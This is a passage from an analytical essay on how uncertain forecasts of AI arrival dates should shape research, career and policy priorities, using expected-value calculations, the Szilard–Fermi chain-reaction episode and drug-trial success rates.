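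This calculation assumes equal trust in the three forecasters. One commenter on Ord's essay gave about a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. The commenter knew that other experts expected later dates, but thought that deferring to them made little difference. That can be reasonable for someone with good reason to trust her own judgment more. Suppose the forecaster with the 4-year median gives her own view 80 percent of the weight and each of the others 10 percent. Her median rises only from 4 years to 5, but her 90 percent date moves from 12 years away to about 25.

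The commenter's own range also seems wide. The commenter gives a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the 80 percent interval runs from about 1.3 years to 19. This supports Ord's second reason, even though the commenter rejects much of the practical advice Ord draws from it.

### What a large revision reveals

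Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of future events. Ord reports that over about five years, its average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. The forecast date therefore moved about 40 years earlier.

Whether the earlier forecasts were unreasonable depends on how wide their ranges were. A forecaster who expects to learn more should sometimes change her probabilities a lot, but large changes can't be common. Events to which she comes to give a 50 percent chance should happen half the time. So if she expects to reach 50 percent for an event in a tenth of cases, she should already give it at least a 5 percent chance. In general, the chance that she ever reaches 50 percent is at most twice the probability she started with.

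The table applies this rule to a forecaster whose median wait for the technology is 50 years at first, but only five years when she forecasts again five years later. She then gives a 50 percent chance that it will arrive within ten years of her first forecast. The figures are based on the assumption that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

| Original 80 percent interval | Original chance of arrival within 10 years | Greatest chance of ever raising it to 50 percent |
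|---|---|---|
| 25 to 100 years | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 17 to 150 years | 3% | 6% |
| 8 to 300 years | 12.5% | 25% |

Such a revision would be almost unbelievable to someone with the narrowest range and moderately surprising to someone with the widest. The fall on Metaculus therefore suggests that anyone who had a median of 50 years and a range of only a few decades was overconfident. It is weaker evidence about the site as a whole, since different people may have been forecasting by the end of the five years. People also discuss this revision because it was so large, so it may not be typical. The newer forecast could also be wrong. If AGI takes another 40 years, the original forecast will have been closer to the truth.

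### Does new evidence narrow the range?

New evidence should narrow a forecaster's range on average, but it can also widen it, so knowing far more about AI than we did a few years ago doesn't by itself justify a narrow range. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog says that the project's own forecasts should narrow on average, but that a year of new data could easily widen them. If progress disappoints, the probability spreads over many later years. The passing of time doesn't guarantee a narrower range either. With the exponential wait in Ana's forecast, the 80 percent interval, assuming the technology arrives, always runs from 3 to 66 years ahead.

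The strongest recent evidence for early dates comes from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...* (November 2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

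A trend this fast leaves less doubt about when AI will reach any particular horizon. The table starts from 27 hours and is based on a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| One working year | 1.9 years | 6.2 years |
| Ten working years | 2.9 years | 9.5 years |
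| A hundred working years | 3.9 years | 12.9 years |

If the fast trend continues, requiring a horizon of a century instead of a month delays the date by only about three years. But the table assumes that some finite horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say a huge weakness of this method is that nobody knows which horizon would let an AI company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They add that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

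Ord made a similar point in an interview recorded in July 2026, where he described 14 common mistakes about AI timelines. One is to extrapolate a trend that has no clear endpoint. A model may master one benchmark after another without anyone knowing how many more abilities it needs. Another is to assume that inputs such as computing power will keep growing at the same rate, when some of the recent growth came from moving existing chip production to AI. Ord also thought that an extraordinarily intelligent system might still need between six months and 20 years to match experienced people, depending on the job.

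Ord also noted that recent gains were concentrated in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November report weakens this reason for expecting later dates, because it also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but it doesn't refute his other reasons.

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how quickly confidence can change. In August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors wrote that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt "somewhat more confident". According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, Kokotajlo then gave a 23 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

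In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts before 2028. They also think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

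Their simpler methods date this AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model gives a median as early as February 2027. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same recent acceleration or on companies' reports about themselves. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The spread between the methods' central dates also does not include the uncertainty within each method.

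Other experts still expect much later dates. Responses to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey implied only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and an 80 percent chance before 2100. The survey's threshold for AGI is similar, but not identical, to the AI Futures Project's. Suppose someone gives the two groups equal weight and takes the AI Futures Project's chance of AGI before 2028 as 50 percent. Her own chance before 2028 is then at least 25 percent, so her 10 percent date is 2027 at the latest. Even if she assumes the AI Futures Project is certain that AGI will arrive before 2100, her 90 percent date is only around 2100. Her 80 percent interval runs between these two dates, so it is more than 70 years wide.

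The survey's experts had not seen METR's November findings, and some would probably now give earlier dates. She might also have good reasons to trust one group more. But unless she dismisses the survey's experts almost entirely, the new evidence mostly moves the early end of her range earlier and does little to rule out late dates.

### Why a single named year misleads

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might transform the world within a few years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but given readers less to examine.

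The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still the single year he thought most likely and partly because changing it would have been a nuisance. Several co-authors had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

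A named year can also stay the same while the forecasts behind it change. Lifland's median for AI better than top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who saw only that subtitle and the title of the original story might think the forecasters had never changed their minds.

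Ord points out that if an expert says "four years", most people will understand something like three to five. Kokotajlo's distribution in March had a median four years away, but with a 10 percent chance of arrival within about a year and a 10 percent chance of a wait longer than about 25 years. Ord calculates that it implied a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later still. Naming only the most likely term would leave out 65 percent of the probability.

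People may also dismiss a forecaster who names a year as soon as that year passes, even if she always thought a later date more likely. Ord expects them to dismiss *AI 2027* in this way. When a reader asked how to describe the uncertainty to friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

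## How should an uncertain date change what is done first?

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser (2014) disagreed about whether the date of human-level AI should affect what researchers work on now. In the paraphrased record of their conversation, Muehlhauser complained that many AI researchers said human-level AI was 300 years away without having thought about it. Others told him that nobody could give a probability. He replied that they were already relying on one, for example by saving for retirement on the assumption that AI would not overturn the economy within 15 years.

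Steinhardt had more sympathy for the researchers. He said even the best long-range forecasters had done badly, so researchers do better to find the next fundamental problem and work on it. He would do the same work whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. A date ten years away might change his mind, but he thought that very unlikely. Muehlhauser answered that the date was "totally relevant to what should be worked on now". Someone who expects AI in more than 150 years might do more good in biosecurity than in AI safety. Steinhardt then conceded that some estimate of the date should influence which field, or perhaps subfield, a person enters, but he still thought it should have little effect on which problems they work on there.

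This is a large concession, because the choice of subfield determines much of what a researcher will be able to do for the next decade or two. Steinhardt wanted to treat AI safety as a scale of problems, running from the systems of 2014 to those of a few decades later, but he warned that solving the easier problems might take quite different work from solving the harder ones. He recommended starting by turning people's intuitive wishes for a system into formal specifications. Whether that was the right next problem depended on how AI would develop, so he too was relying on a forecast, though not one about dates.

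The view still has defenders. johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, takes much the same position as Steinhardt.

### Probability times leverage

The leverage of an effort is how much it achieves if the technology arrives at a given date. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the technology arrives in successive periods, and L₁, L₂ and so on a project's leverage in each. The project's expected value is

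p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + p₃ × L₃ + …

with a last term for the chance that the technology never arrives.

If one project has more leverage than another at every date, changing the probabilities of those dates cannot reverse their order. Steinhardt is right that the date doesn't matter in that case, while Muehlhauser is right when the order differs between dates. Suppose a quick project achieves 10 units of good no matter when the technology arrives, while a slow one achieves 15 if the technology takes more than ten years and nothing if it comes sooner. The slow project is better as long as the chance of arrival within ten years is below one third. Even a forecaster who raises that chance from 5 to 25 percent should still choose the slow project.

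A decision therefore often needs a much less precise forecast than people try to give. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues from experience that most new forecasts make no difference to someone who already has a strong plan. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models. She accepts that a good forecast can still be worth making, and that some proposals suit fewer possible dates than hers.

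People often replace the whole sum with a single date, usually the median. Consider again the forecaster who in 2026 gave a technology a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2034, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2098. She can join a research programme that will deliver in 2046 or one that will deliver in 2052, and either is worthless if the technology arrives first. If she plans for 2050, she will give the first programme its full value and the second none. But her forecast implies a 58 percent chance that the first will deliver in time and a 46 percent chance that the second will. If the second would achieve one and a half times as much as the first when it succeeds, she should choose it, but planning for the median would rule it out.

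The median also doesn't show which arrival dates would make work most valuable. Suppose a third project has ten times as much leverage if the technology arrives before 2034 as it does if the technology arrives later. She gives arrival before 2034 only a 10 percent chance, but it accounts for more than half of the project's expected value.

### What it costs to be late

Ord, who argued for wide ranges in the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, applied this reasoning to writing books. After *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time for another. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, getting a contract, writing, the publisher's delay and a year or more in readers' hands. But Ord gives only about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so a new book would keep about 80 percent of the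 value he would otherwise expect from it.

The 80 percent is somewhat generous, because a book counts as a full success even if AI arrives just after the book starts to have an effect. Ord's median is 2038, about 12 years after he wrote the essay, so by his probabilities the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived falls from 80 percent in year five to 50 percent in year twelve. If the book's benefits were spread evenly over those seven years, it would keep about 65 percent of its value. The loss would be larger under Kokotajlo's forecast. In March 2026 his median, for a somewhat different threshold, was four years away, so a five-year book would lose more than half its value.

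Even losing half of a project's expected value is small compared with the differences between projects. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. A project that loses half its value only has to start out twice as good to match one that loses nothing. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI.

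His examples of slow work that succeeded include Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who pledge part of their income to charity. He and the philosopher William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Such examples show that large multiples are possible, but not how common they are. Many organisations never grow, so the comparison should use the average over all of them, successful or not.

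Ord also notes that direct work on AI safety is more valuable today because few people do it now compared with the number who probably will later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

### Whether to take a master's degree

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, works through a decision in which that second consideration settles the answer. The post appeared on the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. A student who wants to improve AI policy can start an entry-level job in January 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective in each later year up to the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV matters more and the degree makes no difference. The example counts nothing for what she does while studying.

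If she takes the end of 2033 as her median date for transformative AI and plans only for that date, the options tie. She gets seven years of work without the degree, or five years with it at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven. When tlevin replaces the median with a distribution of dates, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

The next step is to consider what tlevin calls decision importance instead of the date of AI's arrival. Decision importance is the share of the decisions shaping AI's long-run effects that people will make in each period. Some of these decisions come before any given AI milestone and many come after it, so some work can still be useful after AI arrives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives roughly a 25 percent chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by September 2028, but puts only 15 percent of decision importance before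 2029.

Finally, tlevin multiplies each period by the leverage of one person's work in it and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Importance adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the multipliers, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to the end of 2036. The degree scores higher, with nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 after that. With the multipliers, the job scores higher, at 87 to the degree's 61 or so.

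The higher multiplier for early dates rests on two arguments that tlevin takes from Greenblatt. If powerful AI comes late, many more people, including world leaders, will have started working on its risks, so one more person will matter less. If it comes soon, we probably already know which companies will build it, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office, so people can aim their work better. Kokotajlo had publicly raised the first argument some years earlier in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), where he asks whether he should systematically lean towards acting as if AI will come soon, because safety work would then be more neglected.

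These arguments indicate the direction of the adjustment but not its size. The multipliers of 3 and one third come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin writes that they may be "totally wrong". If the early multiplier is m, the job scores 15m + 45 and the degree scores 63, so the job scores higher whenever m is above 1.2, well below the survey's 3. The multiplier of one third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, because by then the student is equally effective either way.

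Changing the other assumptions moves this threshold. If the 40 percent boost lasted beyond 2036 and the multiplier of one third applied to those later years, the two options would tie at about 1.6. Some of the 15 percent must also belong to decisions made before January 2027, which the student can't affect. If only 10 percent falls in 2027 and 2028, the options would tie at 1.8. A multiplier of 3 still favours the job in each of these cases. For the degree to match the job at that multiplier, it would have to double her effectiveness.

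The result is just as sensitive to the probabilities. Even with the leverage multipliers left at 1, the job would win by 65 to 63 if the student moved five percentage points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029. Greenblatt gave his figures before METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic, which is the kind of evidence that might justify such a change.

The example is weak evidence about education in general, because the student already wants to work on AI policy and can get a job in it, and the degree is only moderately useful. A footnote to the post says a master's is a fairly flexible investment, since it remains useful if AI does not arrive before 2029. Research aimed specifically at late dates is a worse investment, because researchers have to guess what AI and the world will be like by then.

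### Are early dates really higher-leverage?

Five months earlier, Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had questioned the assumption behind multipliers like these. In it, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches automation first, progress then speeds up sharply, and governments have prepared little. By 2035 the leader is probably still American, but it could be a different company or a government project, and people have had years of experience with capable AI. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

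Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

People who argue for early dates usually compare only the first factor. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second as well by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe wrecks civilisation, that people with good enough values hold power, and that society then avoids serious mistakes in developing and combining those values. Taylor's figures for 2035 are 0.80, 0.96, 0.65 and 0.55, which multiply to 0.27.

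| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 remains the best of the three dates. The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill gives a much lower probability that people with good enough values will hold power. Only the ratios matter for choosing between dates, and Taylor and MacAskill are closer on those. Taylor thinks the future is worth 1.3 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill thinks 1.5 times. Both think a small group is more likely to seize power if AI comes very soon, and authoritarian governments will have more influence if it comes late.

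Someone who can reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore needs to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly have at least this much more effect in the 2027 scenario, so they should concentrate on early dates. Funders probably don't, because a sudden arrival would leave them short of skilled people rather than money, and they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time available. The note suggests that they focus on dates nearer 2035.

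Later dates also leave time for money and staff to grow. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at those rates would give it two to six times its current resources. But other people's efforts would grow too, which would reduce what each extra person or dollar adds.

The answer changes again for people who want to make the future better if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing coups that rely on AI. The value of their work is the improvement they make multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, since a takeover would cancel the improvement. Taylor and MacAskill think that chance is higher at later dates, because more people will have worked on the problem and progress will probably be slower. They can't tell whether the possible improvement is larger or smaller then, so they tentatively recommend dates around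 2045 for this work.

Their numbers are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Taylor calls the figures for three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", and both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They initially expected later dates to be better and changed their minds mainly after considering China's position. The formula is more convincing than the estimates because it identifies a factor that arguments for early dates usually leave out.

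The formula can also be applied to tlevin's student, though the periods don't match exactly. If her multiplier of 3 measures only how much takeover risk one person can remove, Forethought's estimates would cut it to between 1.9 and 2.3. That is still well above 1.2, so she should take the job. If she wants to improve a future without a takeover, Forethought's reasoning suggests a multiplier below 1, so she should take the degree. Two students with the same timelines can therefore rightly make opposite choices if their goals differ.

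### Dividing effort between early and late dates

The advice was different when AI seemed further away. Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* started from surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 to 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he thought specific safety research might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. It might address the wrong risk, somebody might have done it anyway, or later tools might make it far easier. An hour spent recruiting people, by contrast, might produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He therefore recommended first building up people, money and influence and working out which problems mattered most, and leaving most of the specific research until later.

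Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that this neglects the chance of an early arrival. People not yet in the field can help if AI comes late, but only today's researchers can help if it comes soon. He used a model to compare the value of one extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away.

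His main assumption is that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each doubling of total effort might then add about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so the chance grows with the logarithm of effort. One more unit of effort adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort the problem will receive before the solution is due. If the early problem will get 100 researcher-years and the late one 1,000, an extra researcher-year on the early problem adds ten times as much to the chance of success.

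The value of early work divided by the value of late work is then

(p_E / p_L) × (n_E / n_L) × (r_L / r_E)

where E and L stand for early and late, p is the probability of each case, and n is how useful work done today will prove compared with work done close to the time. Cotton-Barratt collected eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

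| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work, early to late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the time it is needed, late to early | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early work was about three times as valuable as late work, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. The last row is for a second model, in which work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to the effort so far also adds 1 percent to all future effort. In that model the value ratio is the first row times the last, 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

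Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work on the two cases is of broadly similar value, with a weak argument for doing more on the early one. The estimates are too uncertain to support a much stronger conclusion, since combining the lowest ones in the first model gives a ratio of about one eighth and combining the highest gives about 150.

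A rerun today would probably favour early dates more strongly. Ord's median for transformative AI is now about 12 years away, so arrival within 20 years is at least as likely as arrival in the following 50. Setting the first ratio to 1 and keeping the other medians gives 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both would favour the early case. The other ratios have surely changed too. Far more people now work on AI that might arrive soon than did in 2015, which lowers the value of adding one more person.

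Planning for a late date still requires guessing what the world will be like by then. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and other companies may have overtaken the current leaders. He suggests putting less weight on plans that depend on the people and companies now in charge, and being more open to plans that look politically impossible today. In the Wiblin interview, he gives the example of a European or international alternative to an American AI project, which would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important thing to work on if it were ten years away.

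### One person's choice and a community's

A community should usually prepare for several possible arrival dates, even if each member works on only one, because returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt modelled. The thousandth person to prepare for an early arrival achieves much less than the first few.

Suppose 100 researchers have to divide themselves between an early case with a 20 percent chance and a late case with an 80 percent chance. An extra person on either case is worth its probability divided by the number of people who will ever work on it, and the best division makes these two values equal. The result depends on who will join later:

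| If the technology comes late | Best number on the early case now | Best number on the late case now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else joins | 20 | 80 |
| 200 more join, whatever today's researchers do | 60 | 40 |
| 400 more join, whatever today's researchers do | 100 | 0 |
| Today's late-case researchers recruit two more each | 20 | 80 |

In the second row, 60 people work on the early case and 240 eventually work on the late one, so the probability per person is the same for both (0.2/60 = 0.8/240). The early case gets three times its share of the probability because people who join later can help only with the late case. In the last row, new people join only if today's late-case researchers bring them in. Recruitment then triples whatever effort the late case gets now, so the best split matches the probabilities again. Much of the disagreement about early and late dates may be about whether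 future workers will join anyway or need someone to recruit and train them.

Ord distinguishes hedging from betting. A community hedges when it puts somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. It bets when it acts as if an early date were certain and doesn't prepare for the others. As the table shows, you can't always determine which a community is doing from its share of effort. Putting all 100 people on the early case is sensible if 400 others really will come later, but otherwise it is a reckless bet.

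Ord thinks that governments hedge far too little against early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may be betting on it rather than hedging, though he admits that nobody can see the whole portfolio. tlevin firmly rejects the degree, but is also unsure that the field's current division of effort is far from what the leverage-weighted figures imply. These two positions are compatible because a multiplier applies to the next person to join. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption, a threefold advantage for early work disappears once three times as many people are doing it.

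An individual's priorities therefore depend on what other people are doing as well as on the dates. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that people don't each need to hedge against every date. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should keep at it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive sooner. If the community has divided itself well, one more person adds about as much value whichever date she prepares for, so she can choose the work she is unusually good at.

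A government has less freedom to specialise, because often nobody else will cover the dates it ignores. Ord compares its position to that of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor should not simply pick the experts whose date suits the budget. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, or it will have wasted the ten years if the eruption comes late. Waiting for the experts to agree would be even worse, because they may not agree until the eruption begins.

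Fear of looking foolish can distort these choices in either direction. Ord says people avoid long projects because they imagine the regret of seeing AI make years of work obsolete. Cotton-Barratt worried that people also avoid preparing for an unlikely early date, because the work will probably look wasted once the date has passed. If an early arrival has a 20 percent chance, preparing for it will look unnecessary four times out of five, even if it was the best use of the time.

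## Is a 10 percent chance of success enough to justify a difficult approach?

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about uranium. Chemists in Germany had just discovered that a uranium nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released more neutrons, these could split other nuclei, and such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalls that their colleague Isidor Rabi passed on the request and came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and said he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

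Szilard and Rabi did not dispute the number. As Szilard tells it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi still set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, so he apparently thought a 10 percent chance justified an experiment but not keeping physics secret. The same chance can justify one action and not another, depending on the drawbacks and benefits of each.

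### What the prize has to be worth

Rabi was talking about a danger, but the same calculation applies to a project that might succeed. If an approach has a success chance of p, costs C and is worth V when it succeeds, its expected gain is

p × V − C

An approach has positive expected net value when the value of success is greater than the cost divided by the probability of success. With a 10 percent chance, success must be worth more than ten times the cost. At 30 percent it must be worth more than 3.3 times the cost, and at 1 percent more than 100 times.

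A difficult approach should be compared with what the same people and money would achieve elsewhere, which can be worth well more than the budget. Suppose a team has $5 million to spend, and its next-best project would produce results worth $8 million. An approach with a 10 percent chance of success is then justified only if success would be worth more than $80 million, rather than the $50 million needed to cover the budget. Because a very good team has better alternatives, it should turn down some long shots that an average team should accept, unless it is also more likely to succeed at them.

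The value of success is easy to overstate. If another laboratory would solve the problem three years later anyway, success is worth only what people gain from having the solution three years sooner. The solution also has to be useful under the conditions that actually arise. Suppose an approach has a 40 percent chance of working technically, but helps only if a convenient assumption with a 15 percent chance of being true holds. Its chance of both working and helping is 6 percent. A harder approach with a 10 percent chance and no such assumption is the better bet if the costs and the value of success are the same.

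Expected value is an average, so it is a better guide for people who can make many attempts than for those who can make only a few. A funder that backs 50 independent approaches at 10 percent each can expect about five successes and has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting none. A researcher with time for three such attempts in her career has a 73 percent chance of never succeeding. She may reasonably want better odds than the funder does, even if they agree about every number. The funder can reduce this difference by continuing to employ people whose approaches failed for good reasons.

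### Paying for a test first

The ten-times rule assumes that people must commit to the whole approach at once. Often they can try a small part first and use the result to decide whether to continue.

Suppose an approach has a 10 percent chance of success and would be worth 60. It costs 1 to test and 10 to complete. Someone who commits to all of it can expect 0.1 × 60 − 11, a loss of 5. If the test shows for certain whether the approach will work, and she can stop when it won't, she can expect

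−1 + 0.1 × (60 − 10) = 4

Suppose an approach has a 10 percent chance of success, a test that shows whether it will work costs 1, and completing it costs 10. A developer who commits to both at the start needs a prize of 110 to break even. If she completes the work only when the test succeeds, she always pays for the test but pays for completion only one time in ten, so the prize she needs falls to 20.

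Real tests are less decisive. If the test also passes a share f of the approaches that will fail, the expected gain is 4 − 9f. The gain is 2.2 when f is 20 percent, and the approach is not worth starting when f is above 44 percent. Continuing a bad approach has the same effect whether the test was misleading or nobody was willing to cancel it. If a manager cancels only half of the approaches that fail a perfect test, the expected gain of 4 becomes an expected loss of 0.5.

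Szilard's test was unusually cheap and informative. Columbia University already had a suitable detector, so he needed only a source of slow neutrons. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work. A less wealthy friend, an inventor, lent him $2,000, which he used to rent a gram of radium. In a single afternoon in March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons they were looking for. The result made a chain reaction much more likely but did not prove it was possible. He and Fermi spent the next few months on a design that used uranium and water, until a visiting physicist pointed out an error in their reasoning and Szilard turned to graphite.

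Drug companies routinely face such odds. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected published failure rates going back to 1963 and found that 80 to 91 percent of drugs entering human trials never reached the market. Several of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, and they use the failures to argue for other ways of screening drugs. That is a reason for caution about their explanation of the failures, but their overall rate is close to other researchers' figures.

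Two of those figures are more recent. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives an approval rate of 6.7 percent for 2014 to 2023, using data from the research firm Citeline. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022 and found an average rate of 14.3 percent per company. Pooling their 2,092 drugs and 274 approvals gives 13.1 percent. Much of the gap between 6.7 and 14.3 probably comes from what the researchers counted. Citeline counts programmes, so a drug tested against three diseases can fail three times, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once and look for its first approval. 10 percent is a fair round number for the chance that a new drug entering trials will be approved.

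Companies do not pay for all the trials at once. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in large numbers of patients. The middle column below gives Norstella's rates, and multiplying them gives the last column.

| About to start | Chance of passing this stage | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28% | 14% |
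| Phase III | 55% | 51% |
| Regulator's review | 92% | 92% |

By the time a company pays for the largest trials, the odds of success are about even. Suppose, with invented costs, that the three phases cost 5, 15 and 80. A company that had to commit to all three at the start would need a prize of about 1,500 to break even. A company that can stop after any failure spends 23 on average and needs a prize of about 340.

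A low success rate can be a sign that staging is working. According to Norstella, the share of drugs that pass Phase I fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to below 40 percent, partly because companies now measure early biological signs of an effect and stop when they don't find any. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?*, a review of recently approved drugs, calls this strategy "fail early". But success rates have also fallen in Phase III, where failures are the most expensive, so better staging can't explain the whole decline.

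AI may be starting to help drugs pass Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. They did no better in Phase II. If pass rates in later phases stayed at Norstella's averages, a 75 percent pass rate in Phase I would raise the chance of approval from 6.7 to about 11 percent. The sample is small, and industry-wide success rates have not changed since the previous year.

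The companies' survival doesn't prove that every 10 percent bet is a good one. Schuhmacher and colleagues report that large companies spend $6.1 billion on research and development for each new drug, a ratio they call economically unsustainable. But the success rate alone is a poor measure of how well a company has chosen, because one very large success can pay for many failures. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18, at 8.1 percent, but sold nearly $200 billion worth of a single drug, Humira, between 2002 and 2023. Humira reached the market before the period they studied, so its success isn't evidence about AbbVie's later choices.

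### Trying several approaches at once

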